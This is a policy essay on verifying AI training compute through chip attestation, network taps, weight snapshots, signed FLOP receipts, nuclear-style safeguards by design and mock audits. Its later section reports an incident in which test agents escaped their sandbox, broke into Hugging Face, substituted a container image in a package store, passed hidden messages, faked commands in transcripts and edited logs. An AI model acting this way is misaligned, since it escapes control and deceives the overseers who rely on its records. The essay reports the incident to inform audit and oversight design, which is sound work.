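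Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These are targets, as nobody has built the system. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, so the taps and audit clusters would have to cost less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. The cost depends heavily on how much traffic crosses the monitored links, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

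### Taps around a training run

The design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers without exchanging much data with other groups, so the owner can put a monitored boundary around each group. Taps on that boundary would copy every request and reply. A large training run needs constant, fast communication among thousands of chips, so either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or the verifier has to tap the much faster links inside it.

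Taps at a boundary around the whole cluster would record the training data going in and any weights coming out, but not the steps in between. The verifier would have to check those steps by re-running samples of the training record. The verifier would still hold hashes of the data that entered the cluster, so the developer couldn't substitute a cleaner dataset later. Tapping the internal links would show far more, but it may require sampling the light at random because hashing everything would be too expensive. Engineers also still have to find out whether simple splitters work reliably at the speeds of those links.

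Taps at the boundary can't reveal data that was already inside when they were installed. As an optional remedy, Cankaya proposes filling all memory and storage with random noise, then requesting randomly chosen parts of it under a strict time limit. A server hiding a model in its memory would not have room for all the noise. Fetching the missing part from another server would take one or two microseconds, about ten times longer than reading it from local memory. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Cankaya does not know of any experiment that has used this timing difference to tell two servers' memories apart.

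There is also disagreement about what to measure. Cankaya thinks a model's total training compute is not enough to judge whether a state is following an agreement, and wants evidence detailed enough to identify each pass of data through a model. That level of detail may be right for a treaty that bans particular uses of AI, but a customer or regulator who only wants to know whether a run stayed below 10^25 FLOP would need much less.

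### Attested network cards

A network card carries all the traffic between a server and the other servers in its cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom card could check and sign this traffic for a whole server or a small group of servers. They note that Amazon is already working on custom cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. Early versions could rely on locks, seals, sensors and cameras for physical protection.

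If the network card has its own root of trust, it can attest to its firmware as a GPU does. It could also record the exchanges between servers during training, which taps on the outer boundary would miss. But it is a programmable device, far more complicated than a splitter, so the verifier has to trust whoever made it. GPUs in the same server also usually exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. As manufacturers connect more GPUs this way, the card will handle a smaller share of the communication.

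### Random snapshots of the weights

Shavit proposes that future AI chips record part of the training themselves. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the piece of the model in its memory to the server's storage, and hash it. The moments are random because a developer who could predict them could load fake weights just before each one. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer would then have to produce a training record that leads to exactly that piece of the model.

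An owner might disable the snapshots on its chips, so inspectors would examine a random sample. They would check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer that didn't want inspectors in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

To decide how many chips to inspect, the verifier needs the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. If inspectors visit every T days and the run lasts that long, then

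q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−r × T))

where H is the amount of compute in the run, a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns, and r is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the share of chips that must have taken part in the run, and the second is the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot. The number of chips to inspect is then

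s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where p is the desired chance of catching the run.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. In Shavit's example, the training run uses 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 115,000 chip-days at the chips' theoretical peak speed. Finishing in 30 days takes about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the developer's total. Each of those chips has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one snapshot during the run, so q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run, is about 3.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors must examine about 62 chips every 30 days, or roughly 760 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, apparently because it uses a slightly simpler calculation. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one person could cover this developer.

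Inspections work this well only for large training runs. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) on the same 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 of them a year.

Snapshots taken before the run reaches the legal limit are not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. The 760 inspections would therefore catch a developer that goes on to use twice the permitted compute. To catch the developer at about the limit, the verifier has to halve H in the formula, which raises the number of inspections to about 1,500. But the calculation assumes the chips run at their theoretical peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 62 inspections in 30 days would catch it 99.7 per cent of the time.

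The snapshots would slow training somewhat. A run on 10,000 chips would have 1,000 snapshots a day, about one every 86 seconds. If the whole cluster had to wait one second for each snapshot, the run would lose a little over 1 per cent of its time.

The firmware would also need to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Many AI chips do other work, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognise training. He accepts that owners will have to exempt some chips until someone solves this. A developer could then hide a run on these chips, so the verifier would have to keep their number small or confirm that they lack the fast connections large runs need.

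### Signed receipts for computation

Petrie and colleagues want to place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a small second computer, which they call a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

The guarantee processor could count the floating-point operations (FLOP) the chip performs and sign the total. For a run on 10,000 chips, the processors would check each other's signatures, add up their counts without counting any work twice, and sign one statement that the model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The verifier would not learn the exact number. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key, and that chip could no longer sign its counts.

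With such receipts, compute accounting would no longer depend on guesses about utilisation. If every chip the developer owns produced receipts, the verifier could also confirm that none of the chips had contributed to an undeclared run above the threshold. The accounting would still need a rule for recomputation, because the processor counts recomputed operations too. No one knows how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

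*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests making do with the H100's built-in counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing enclosed processors for international agreements. It cites an estimate that secure metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it in 2032 at the earliest.

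### How the options compare

| Feature | Lead time | Works on existing hardware? | Trust in the manufacturer | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Available; years for a version that withstands states | Yes, on the H100 and later | High: Nvidia's keys and firmware | What the chip is computing |
| Fleet Intelligence | Available | Yes, by installing software | High: Nvidia also runs the service | Data, code and purpose of a job |
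| Network taps | Months to install, once tested; still a draft | Yes | Low: each side uses its own devices | Activity inside the boundary |
| Attested network cards | No firm estimate | Probably, by replacing cards | High, but in the card's maker | Links inside a server |
| Weight snapshots | Needs research | Only if the chip has the right security features | High: the chipmaker signs the firmware | Exempt chips and small runs |
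| Signed FLOP receipts | About 5.5 to 8 years to become common | Mostly no | High, unless states can inspect design and production | Older chips without the feature |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. It concludes that attestation for ordinary commercial use needs only engineering work, while attestation that could withstand a hostile state still needs research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but considers external devices the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. It concludes that a determined state could probably get around both until researchers make substantial progress.

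These assessments suggest different choices for different verifiers. For a company that wants to reassure its customers, attestation and a log from a cloud provider are probably enough, because few customers suspect a conspiracy between the developer and Nvidia. Two rival governments should invest in taps, because they could install taps long before chips with guarantee processors become common. Chip manufacturing is also concentrated in a few companies, which makes it possible to require new chip features, but that concentration may not last until the features are ready.

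None of the options helps with chips the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. If dangerous models come to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Better monitoring of known chips may even encourage a dishonest developer to acquire hidden ones.

### Recording and restricting

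Most of these features only record activity. A network tap copies traffic, and Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU or change how it works. Other proposals would let someone restrict what a chip does. Under "offline licensing", a GPU would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance once its licence expired. Depending on its firmware, Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor could either sign a statement about how much compute a run used or stop a run that exceeded a limit.

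Firmware restrictions already exist. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying. But remote shut-off could do more harm than slower mining, because a foreign government could disable chips that a country's hospitals and banks depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that states that import chips will resist remote shut-off for this reason. It also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as their model, can inspect nuclear facilities but can't disable them.

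Petrie and colleagues reply that the rules could require the approval of several major states, so that no single government could use them for its own ends. This would make abuse harder, but it would do little to reassure a small country outside that group. Their better answer is that the devices can work without any enforcement. A state that found a violation would then have to respond with diplomacy, sanctions or other ordinary means.

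Recording also carries risks. Utilisation figures can reveal when a company is training a new model, and location data shows where its most valuable equipment is. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes the risk that governments might use registries and monitoring against political opponents, or that large companies might shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

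Several designs reduce these risks. Cankaya's taps send out only hashes, and an open-source agent lets customers see what it collects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends monitoring only very large amounts of compute, which would exempt universities and small firms. Determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance without special chips, as Petrie and colleagues argue, but this is a weak defence of equipment that would make surveillance cheaper.

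A feature that now only records may later restrict the chip as well. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if the owner doesn't install it. These updates are meant to fix security flaws, but whoever signs them could also use them to add new rules, or withhold them to stop the chip. A buyer who wants only recording should therefore find out who can sign new firmware and whether the device can physically interrupt the chip. A guarantee processor can interrupt it because everything passes through the processor, while a tap that receives its light from a splitter cannot, whatever its firmware does.

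## What to build first, and how to test that it works

A developer planning a new cluster must choose among these features before it knows who will check its training runs, or how strictly. Designers of nuclear plants have a similar problem, because inspectors arrive years after the main design decisions. So the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) urges them to plan for inspection from the start, an approach it calls safeguards by design. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements, seals and cameras that the agency uses to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

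### How nuclear plants prepare for inspectors

The IAEA's *Safeguards by Design* asks designers to contact the agency early and to consider safeguards together with safety and security. It asks customers to include safeguards in their procurement, and regulators to raise them before licensing. All of this is voluntary and adds no new obligations.

Most of the requests are ordinary. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, a 2019 guide to plants that recover plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, recommends reliable power, good lighting, space for equipment and easy access to seals. It also recommends labelling the circuit breakers so that nobody switches off a camera by accident. Designers can plan cable routes and wall openings before anyone has specified the equipment that will use them.

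Whitlock (2024) explains in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* that brackets, conduits and sealing points usually cost little to add early in the design but a significant amount once the design is final. Some evidence also can't be collected later. Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running, and inspectors can't access the fuel until it reaches the storage pool. The standard design therefore includes monitors that count the fuel bundles on their way to the pool.

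*Safeguards by Design* (2022), by the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators STUK and FANC, describes what happens when safeguards are planned late. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor, some seals were hard to reach, and strict IT security rules made it difficult to send monitoring data out of the plant. A Belgian fuel factory had not planned for safeguards while it was operating, which made gaps in its material accounts harder to justify when it closed. In extreme cases, retrofitting safeguards can delay a reactor's start-up. The regulators don't quantify these problems and benefit from early notice themselves, so their cases are good evidence of what goes wrong but weak evidence of how much early planning saves.

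### The decisions in order

| When | What to decide | What a later retrofit can recover | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the building | Space, power and cable routes for taps; a room for audit computers; inspectors' access | Taps and a room, at a higher price | Independent evidence of earlier traffic |
| Buying chips | Unique identities, attestation, who can sign firmware | An inventory of the chips still in place | Attestation on chips that lack the keys |
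| Choosing software | Deterministic kernels, logging, synchronised clocks | All of these, from the next checkpoint on | Exact re-runs of earlier steps, and readings nobody saved |
| Before the first step | Seeds; commitments to settings, data order and starting weights | Commitments for the rest of the run | Proof that the plan came before the result |
| During the run | Checkpoints, restarts, amendments, regular hashes | Missing checkpoints, by repeating deterministic steps | Lost outside data, such as human ratings |

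The developer should route the fibres that cross the cluster's boundary through one room. Optical splitters weaken the signal, so these links need spare signal strength. Cankaya also proposes monitoring the entrances, the tap cabling and the outer perimeter, and installing sensors for stray radio and sound signals. Experience at Olkiluoto suggests settling the outgoing connection early too. A data centre's security team will probably object to any device that sends data to an outsider, so the team should approve the format and route of the hashes before the network design is final. The IAEA suggests considering a separate network for inspectors' data.

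If the developer leases the building, the landlord may have to pay for preparations that mainly benefit the tenant. The agency has noticed the same problem in nuclear projects and recommends considering all parties' lifetime costs together.

When buying chips, the developer should ask the seller to send the serial numbers directly to the auditor, so that compute accounting doesn't start from the developer's own chip count. The developer should also plan for replacing the chips, because with the lowest-overhead form of determinism, exact re-runs become impossible once nobody has enough of the old ones. Holding one full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model in memory takes about 61 H100s, and training from it takes more. The developer could keep a small group of old chips or reserve some with a cloud company.

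The developer should test deterministic software on text as long as the real run will use, because the slowdown depends on text length. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found to be 23 to 82 per cent slower across different lengths. Checkpoints should also include the state of the data loader and of every component that uses random numbers, because a restarted run may otherwise read the batches in a different order.

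Just before the run, an auditor can test whether the commitments describe a working training setup. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor choose random examples from the committed dataset and that the developer run one complete training step on them from the committed starting weights. They propose proving the result cryptographically, but an auditor with access to the code could repeat the step instead. Either check would reveal a missing seed or the wrong software version while it is still easy to fix.

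Training plans will change during the run. At Finland's spent-fuel disposal site, the designers revised the design of one plant twice after applying for a licence, and had to change the plan for safeguards equipment too. The Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators, STUK and FANC, recommend sorting every modification by its possible effect on safeguards. In a training run, replacing a failed power supply needs only a log entry. A new version of a maths library needs a new container image and a test re-run, and a change to the learning rate needs a committed amendment to the plan.

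### Where the comparison with AI fails

Safeguards by design is voluntary, but it helps nuclear operators prepare for mandatory inspections. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a plant. By contrast, an AI developer that leaves room for taps is preparing for inspections that may never happen.

Even with that duty, voluntary early submission has not worked well by itself. STUK and FANC report that most operators submit their information near the deadline unless national rules or a regulator push them to submit sooner, because waiting seems cheaper in the short term. Finland has since made early submission a legal requirement.

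*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 IAEA tools. Krawec considers compulsory lists of data-centre hardware a sound idea but currently not very feasible, because no central body has the power to demand them. A developer can still give such a list to an auditor it hires, but the auditor can't compel anyone else to provide one.

Nuclear material also persists, so inspectors can measure what is in the store even if the operator's accounts are wrong. A used chip-hour leaves nothing to measure, so early preparation matters even more for training records than for nuclear accounts. It may matter less for buildings, since developers replace clusters much sooner than utilities replace reactors and can correct a poor layout in the next cluster.

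### A budget for a $100 million run

The estimates below are for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. The first three items come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured with 7 billion parameters on 8 H100s, then scaled up |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimated for an optimised program |
| Rolling window of recent weights | Under $0.1 million | Estimated |
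| **Published total** | **About $2–10 million** | |
| Full checkpoints every 1,000 steps, kept for a year | $1.2 million | Calculated from an assumed storage price |
| Network taps and audit computers | $0.3–2.6 million | Calculated from Cankaya's targets, not from prices |

The estimate for taps applies Cankaya's targets of 1 and 10 per cent to the price of 16,384 H100s, which is $492 million at an assumed $30,000 each. A 78-day run uses about a twentieth of a four-year hardware life, so its share of the cost should be about a twentieth.

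The items total roughly $4–14 million, but the true figure could be higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a less optimised hashing program adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which would more than double the estimate for hashing. The estimate for determinism also leaves out the extra cost of tensor parallelism.

Re-running training steps costs extra. At about $3.24 per chip-hour, re-running 300 single steps costs around $30,000 if the developer still has the state from before each one. If an auditor arrives later and has to repeat 29 segments of 1,000 steps, the computing time costs $2.9 million.

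### What a developer can do for about 1 per cent

Deterministic training would exceed this budget, since its lowest measured overhead is 1.6 per cent. Switching determinism on for only parts of a run would do little against fraud, because the developer would know which parts an auditor could check exactly.

The developer could store less data by adapting Nguyen and colleagues' method of saving only randomly chosen segments. The software would hash the model's full state every ten steps, and the servers would hold the past hour's states, about 260 TB in total, or 130 GB per eight-chip server. Every hour, the developer would submit the hashes, and a new public random number would then give each ten-step segment a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. The developer would save the states at the start and end of each chosen segment and delete the others.

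A run of one million steps would leave about 100 of these segments. The sample would almost certainly include at least one false segment if 10 per cent of all segments were false, and would have a 63 per cent chance of including one if 1 per cent were. Honest runs have little time to drift apart in ten steps, so the auditor could set a low tolerance once someone had measured that drift. Nobody has tried this method on a frontier run.

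| Item | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Code, settings, seeds and 62 TB of ordered text | $15,000 |
| 100 ordinary full checkpoints | $117,000 |
| 100 randomly chosen short segments | $235,000 |
| Re-running those segments once | $100,000 |
| Computing time for a rehearsal and mock audit | $40,000 |
| An engineer for logs, hashes and attestation (assumed) | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **About $910,000** |

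The total excludes the auditor's fee, which could easily double it. This package would support claims about how much compute a run used, the order of its stages and whether it began from random weights. It would not reliably reveal a handful of poisoned training examples and would be too weak for a treaty between rival governments.

### A mock audit

A developer should test whether its records work before an auditor asks for them. No company appears to have published a full test of this kind on a frontier model. The closest precedents are Gensyn's OPEN-1B, whose steps anyone can repeat, and the attempts to reproduce Pythia, but both involve open models rather than a company's private records. The procedure and pass marks below are therefore proposals, and a first trial would probably change them.

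1. A small team trains a model on 64 GPUs for a week, using the same software, logs and deletion rules as the main run. It divides the record into 200 segments.
2. The team plants errors before it lodges the hashes and gives a sealed list of them to a third person. Errors planted afterwards would fail the hash check immediately and test nothing else.
3. An outsider requests the records of this run and of 20 past jobs without warning. Jobs that used more chip-hours have a higher chance of selection.
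4. The outsider checks the hashes, re-runs 27 segments of the rehearsal and reconciles the last year's chip-hours.
5. The outsider writes down the findings before anyone opens the list.

The IAEA calls it a gross defect when all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect when some is missing, and a bias defect when only a little is missing. The planted errors should cover the same range, because different checks find errors of different sizes.

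| Size of defect | Planted error | Check that should find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | A whole job missing from the log | Comparison with the chip inventory and power readings |
| Partial | False data batches in 20 of the 200 segments | Re-running segments |
| Bias | Every job's recorded running time 2 per cent too long | Comparison with power readings or the cloud company's bills |

If 20 segments are false, a sample of 27 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The team should also plant some innocent faults, such as a deleted seed, to see whether the outsider mistakes them for fraud.

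| Part of the audit | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| Finding records | Complete within five working days, with at most one incomplete job in 20 and none for the main run |
| Hashes | Every file matches |
| Re-runs | Every segment matches, or both sides agree on the cause of the mismatch |
| Chip-hours | Too little unexplained time in a year for a run of half the legal limit |
| Planted errors | The outsider finds every gross defect and at least one false segment, and calls no innocent fault fraud |

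Under the chip-hours mark, a developer with 10,000 H100s could leave about 3 per cent of the year's chip time unexplained. At 50 per cent utilisation, that is enough for 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under half the EU's threshold. A developer with 100,000 chips could leave only 0.3 per cent unexplained. Its logs are probably not that precise, so it would need other evidence for some of its chips, such as proof that they lack the fast links required for a large run.

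### Telling honest faults from deception

Most of the problems in a first audit will probably be innocent.

| Fault | What the auditor notices | Signs of an honest fault | Signs of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing seed | Nobody can recompute the starting weights | Other runs with the same software also lack it | Only this run lacks it |
| Clock drift | Two jobs seem to use one chip at once | Every job on that server is off by a similar amount | Only some jobs are off |
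| Unlogged restart | The run used more chip-hours than its steps explain | The hardware log shows a crash at that time | Chips drew full power during the gap |
| Expired checkpoint | A requested file no longer exists | The developer deleted it on a date set before the run | The developer deleted it after the request |

An honest mistake can still make a claim impossible to verify. If a developer accidentally lost its seed, it can't show that the model started from random weights, and the auditor should report that claim as unverified. The size of a fault also matters. If the clocks on a 10,000-chip cluster are wrong by 90 seconds, the error is only about ten chip-days.

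A pattern across several faults is more informative than any single one. Suppose an auditor finds 12 discrepancies, and all of them lower the declared compute. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. But some honest faults always shift the figure in the same direction. For example, an unlogged restart always makes a count based on the final number of tokens too low. The auditor therefore has to know which way each kind of fault usually shifts the figure before drawing conclusions.

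Failed re-runs are the hardest case. If a chip silently produced a wrong number during the original run, repeating the re-run on different chips won't help, because every correct re-run will disagree with the record, as it would if the record were forged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling a hardware fault from a forgery as an open problem. A fault typically affects one calculation on one chip, and the steps after it repeat correctly from the damaged weights. The chip may also make the same mistake again when tested. Neither clue is conclusive, because a forger could also change a single step.

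Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. That may not always be possible, since some faults will leave too little evidence for either finding. A third verdict, "unverified", would be more accurate in those cases, but a cheat would try to get it as often as possible. The two sides should therefore set a limit in advance, based on how often honest segments failed in rehearsals. If 1 per cent failed, 300 samples from an honest developer would produce about three mismatches on average, and eight or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The developer should stop deleting files at the first mismatch, and the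 auditor should draw a much larger sample at the eighth.

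## What a developer gains and risks by adopting early

A developer that prepares for audits no one requires spends money now on a benefit that may never come. Some of the preparation is worth paying for anyway, because the company's own engineers, security staff and lawyers can use it.

### Finding faults in training

Hardware fails often in large training runs. According to tianpan.co's *Silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026), Meta's engineers reported 466 job interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. A crash is obvious, but a chip can also produce a wrong number without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) notes that Meta attributed six of its unplanned interruptions to this. Google expected such errors to affect Gemini's training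 "every week or two", in a passage reproduced in HackerNoon's *Gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models training infrastructure*. Meta's rate of one every nine days is consistent with that, but it is a minimum because it covers only the errors that somebody traced.

Testing chips one at a time often misses the faulty ones. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the defects usually cause errors only under certain conditions or after long stress. The wrong values are rare but can be off by large factors. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that an error's size is a poor predictor of its harm, because some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes watching for suspicious weight updates and recomputing the latest step when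 one appears. Keeping a rolling window of recent states would make this recomputation possible.

Determinism makes these faults much easier to find, because if healthy chips always give identical results for identical inputs, any difference points to a fault. Google used exact replay to isolate wrong calculations during Gemini's development, and called its deterministic infrastructure a crucial ingredient of stable training. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, makes all computation, communication and data flow deterministic, according to its *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025). When its engineers add a feature that shouldn't change the results, they check that the loss stays the same to the last bit. They do this to avoid repeating an expensive run because of a software bug, and the report doesn't mention auditors.

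A fixed data order also helps with experiments. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model a second time with ordinary PyTorch on the same batches in the same order, so they could attribute the differences to the software and number format. The order doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so a run can also continue on fewer machines after a hardware failure without changing the training data or its order.

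Whether this pays depends on how much training time it saves. A $100 million run lasting 78 days costs about $1.3 million a day. Determinism that slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent breaks even if it prevents 1.2 to 6.4 days of wasted work. With one silent error every nine days, that is 3 to 18 hours saved per error, if silent errors were the only problem it helped with. Saving 3 hours per error seems easy, but 18 seems doubtful. The package of logs and sampled checkpoints, which costs about $910,000, only has to save 17 hours over the whole run to break even.

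### Protecting weights and software

Attestation can make stolen weights harder to use. The developer keeps the weights encrypted, and its key server releases the key only to machines that can prove they are running approved firmware and software. A thief who copies the files to another machine can't read them. This doesn't stop an attacker who has taken control of an approved program, or an employee who is allowed to export the weights.

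Hashes protect against tampering. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes an attack on OpenAI's own software supply. Agents got an internal package store to save their container image under a trusted image's name, so a machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the agents' image. A machine that compared the image's hash with a signed list would have rejected the substitute. A developer that keeps a training record already hashes its container images, so it would only have to add this comparison.

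### Answering accusations

A developer accused of copying another company's model can show a committed record of training that leads from random weights to the released ones. If a publisher claims that the developer trained on its articles, both sides can appoint an expert to search the ordered data in the record. A search for exact text would miss paraphrases, and the expert would also have to confirm that the data produced the model. Even so, the record would give the developer some evidence to offer, when otherwise it could only deny the claim.

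The same applies to accusations about hardware, such as those that followed from Will DePue's study of Blackwell chips. A developer that had legally rented such chips abroad could respond with attested serial numbers and the cloud company's bills, but if it had bought smuggled chips, the same serial numbers would help prove it. Records are most useful to developers who expect them to support their case, so outsiders have some reason to wonder why a company keeps none.

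### Reconstructing an incident

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved by comparing records. It had preserved files from an outside account that the agents used for storage, and it found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

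OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from a copy of OpenAI's package store, where the agents had left messages for one another. The researchers also read about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. With both, they could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. These records come from tests rather than training, but reinforcement learning produces very similar ones, since the model also attempts tasks with software tools.

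The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, although saving a timestamp with each action would have taken a few bytes. OpenAI's server logs dated some events to the minute as far back as 20 April, but the company told the researchers that it couldn't add times to the transcripts within its limits on time and computing. The researchers had to estimate the times of individual actions, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of them.

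A more serious problem was that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of known steps in the attack. To see how much was missing, the researchers picked random messages from the store and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. OpenAI repeated this test with a larger sample and concluded that the set covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found with a much simpler search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Auditors of training runs could use the same test, for example by picking random jobs from power readings and checking that they appear in the developer's log.

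Even the larger set had gaps. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost stretches when an agent's container restarted. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the store held a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity from the week of the attack.

The researchers also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, though only in small and obvious tests. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts because a separate system had recorded them. The copy of the store was less secure. Agents had administrator access by 19 July and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so the researchers couldn't rule out tampering, though they considered it unlikely. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the store's contents to an outside party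 every hour, the researchers could have checked everything saved before 19 July.

Finding related models also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all jobs that used the family of research models mainly responsible. Six days later, the company shut down another checkpoint it had since identified from the same family. With a register that lists every model's parent, a developer should be able to find all of a model's descendants in one search. Developers will want to do this whenever they discover a serious defect in a model, whether or not anyone audits them.

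OpenAI reports that agents first left messages for one another during training runs in May, and that the research model was trained while agents could do this. A record of which attempts the model learned from could help show whether training had rewarded this behaviour. The outside researchers couldn't investigate whether it had. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited them to 7–13 July. The researchers' own report gives 26 June as the official starting date, but almost all their transcripts were from 7 July or later.

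Keeping logs also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both. After the first alert, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and says the change would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

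### What early adoption costs

Slower training is the easiest drawback to measure, although the figures vary widely. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one of the main operations in language models, can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. Better scheduling made the affected step up to 1.28 times faster. For text generation, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a first deterministic version lowered throughput by about 61.5 per cent and a later one by about 34 per cent. Another project enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many do. These slowdowns seem likely to keep shrinking because developers want determinism for their own debugging and reinforcement learning.

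Making results identical across different types of hardware slows training much more. Partly because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored worse on benchmarks. A frontier developer with a fixed budget and deadline would face the same trade-off between reproducibility and performance.

Engineering time is harder to estimate. Engineers have to build the logs, but the larger burden may be keeping training deterministic through every later change to the software. Meituan's engineers give up some faster ways of dividing up calculations to preserve determinism. A small company with few specialists would probably find this harder than Google does.

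A training record also collects a developer's most valuable secrets in one place. Someone who stole the settings, data and checkpoints could repeat the run without paying for the failed experiments that preceded it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, and suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site. OpenAI took a similar approach when it let the three researchers read unredacted transcripts at its offices. They could publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. This suggests that developers can control leaks in a single review by people they trust. Regular audits by a firm that also works for competitors would be riskier.

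Lawyers may worry more about lawsuits. A list of training data can clear a developer of copying, but it can also prove that the developer copied. Logs also show what staff knew and when. On the day OpenAI published its report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used it to report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. Wijk and colleagues knew that their own report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers, and say this influenced some of their drafting and redactions. Keeping no records is also legally risky, because the company would lack evidence for its defence, and courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit. The safest course is probably to set a deletion schedule before the training run and suspend deletion as soon as a dispute seems likely.

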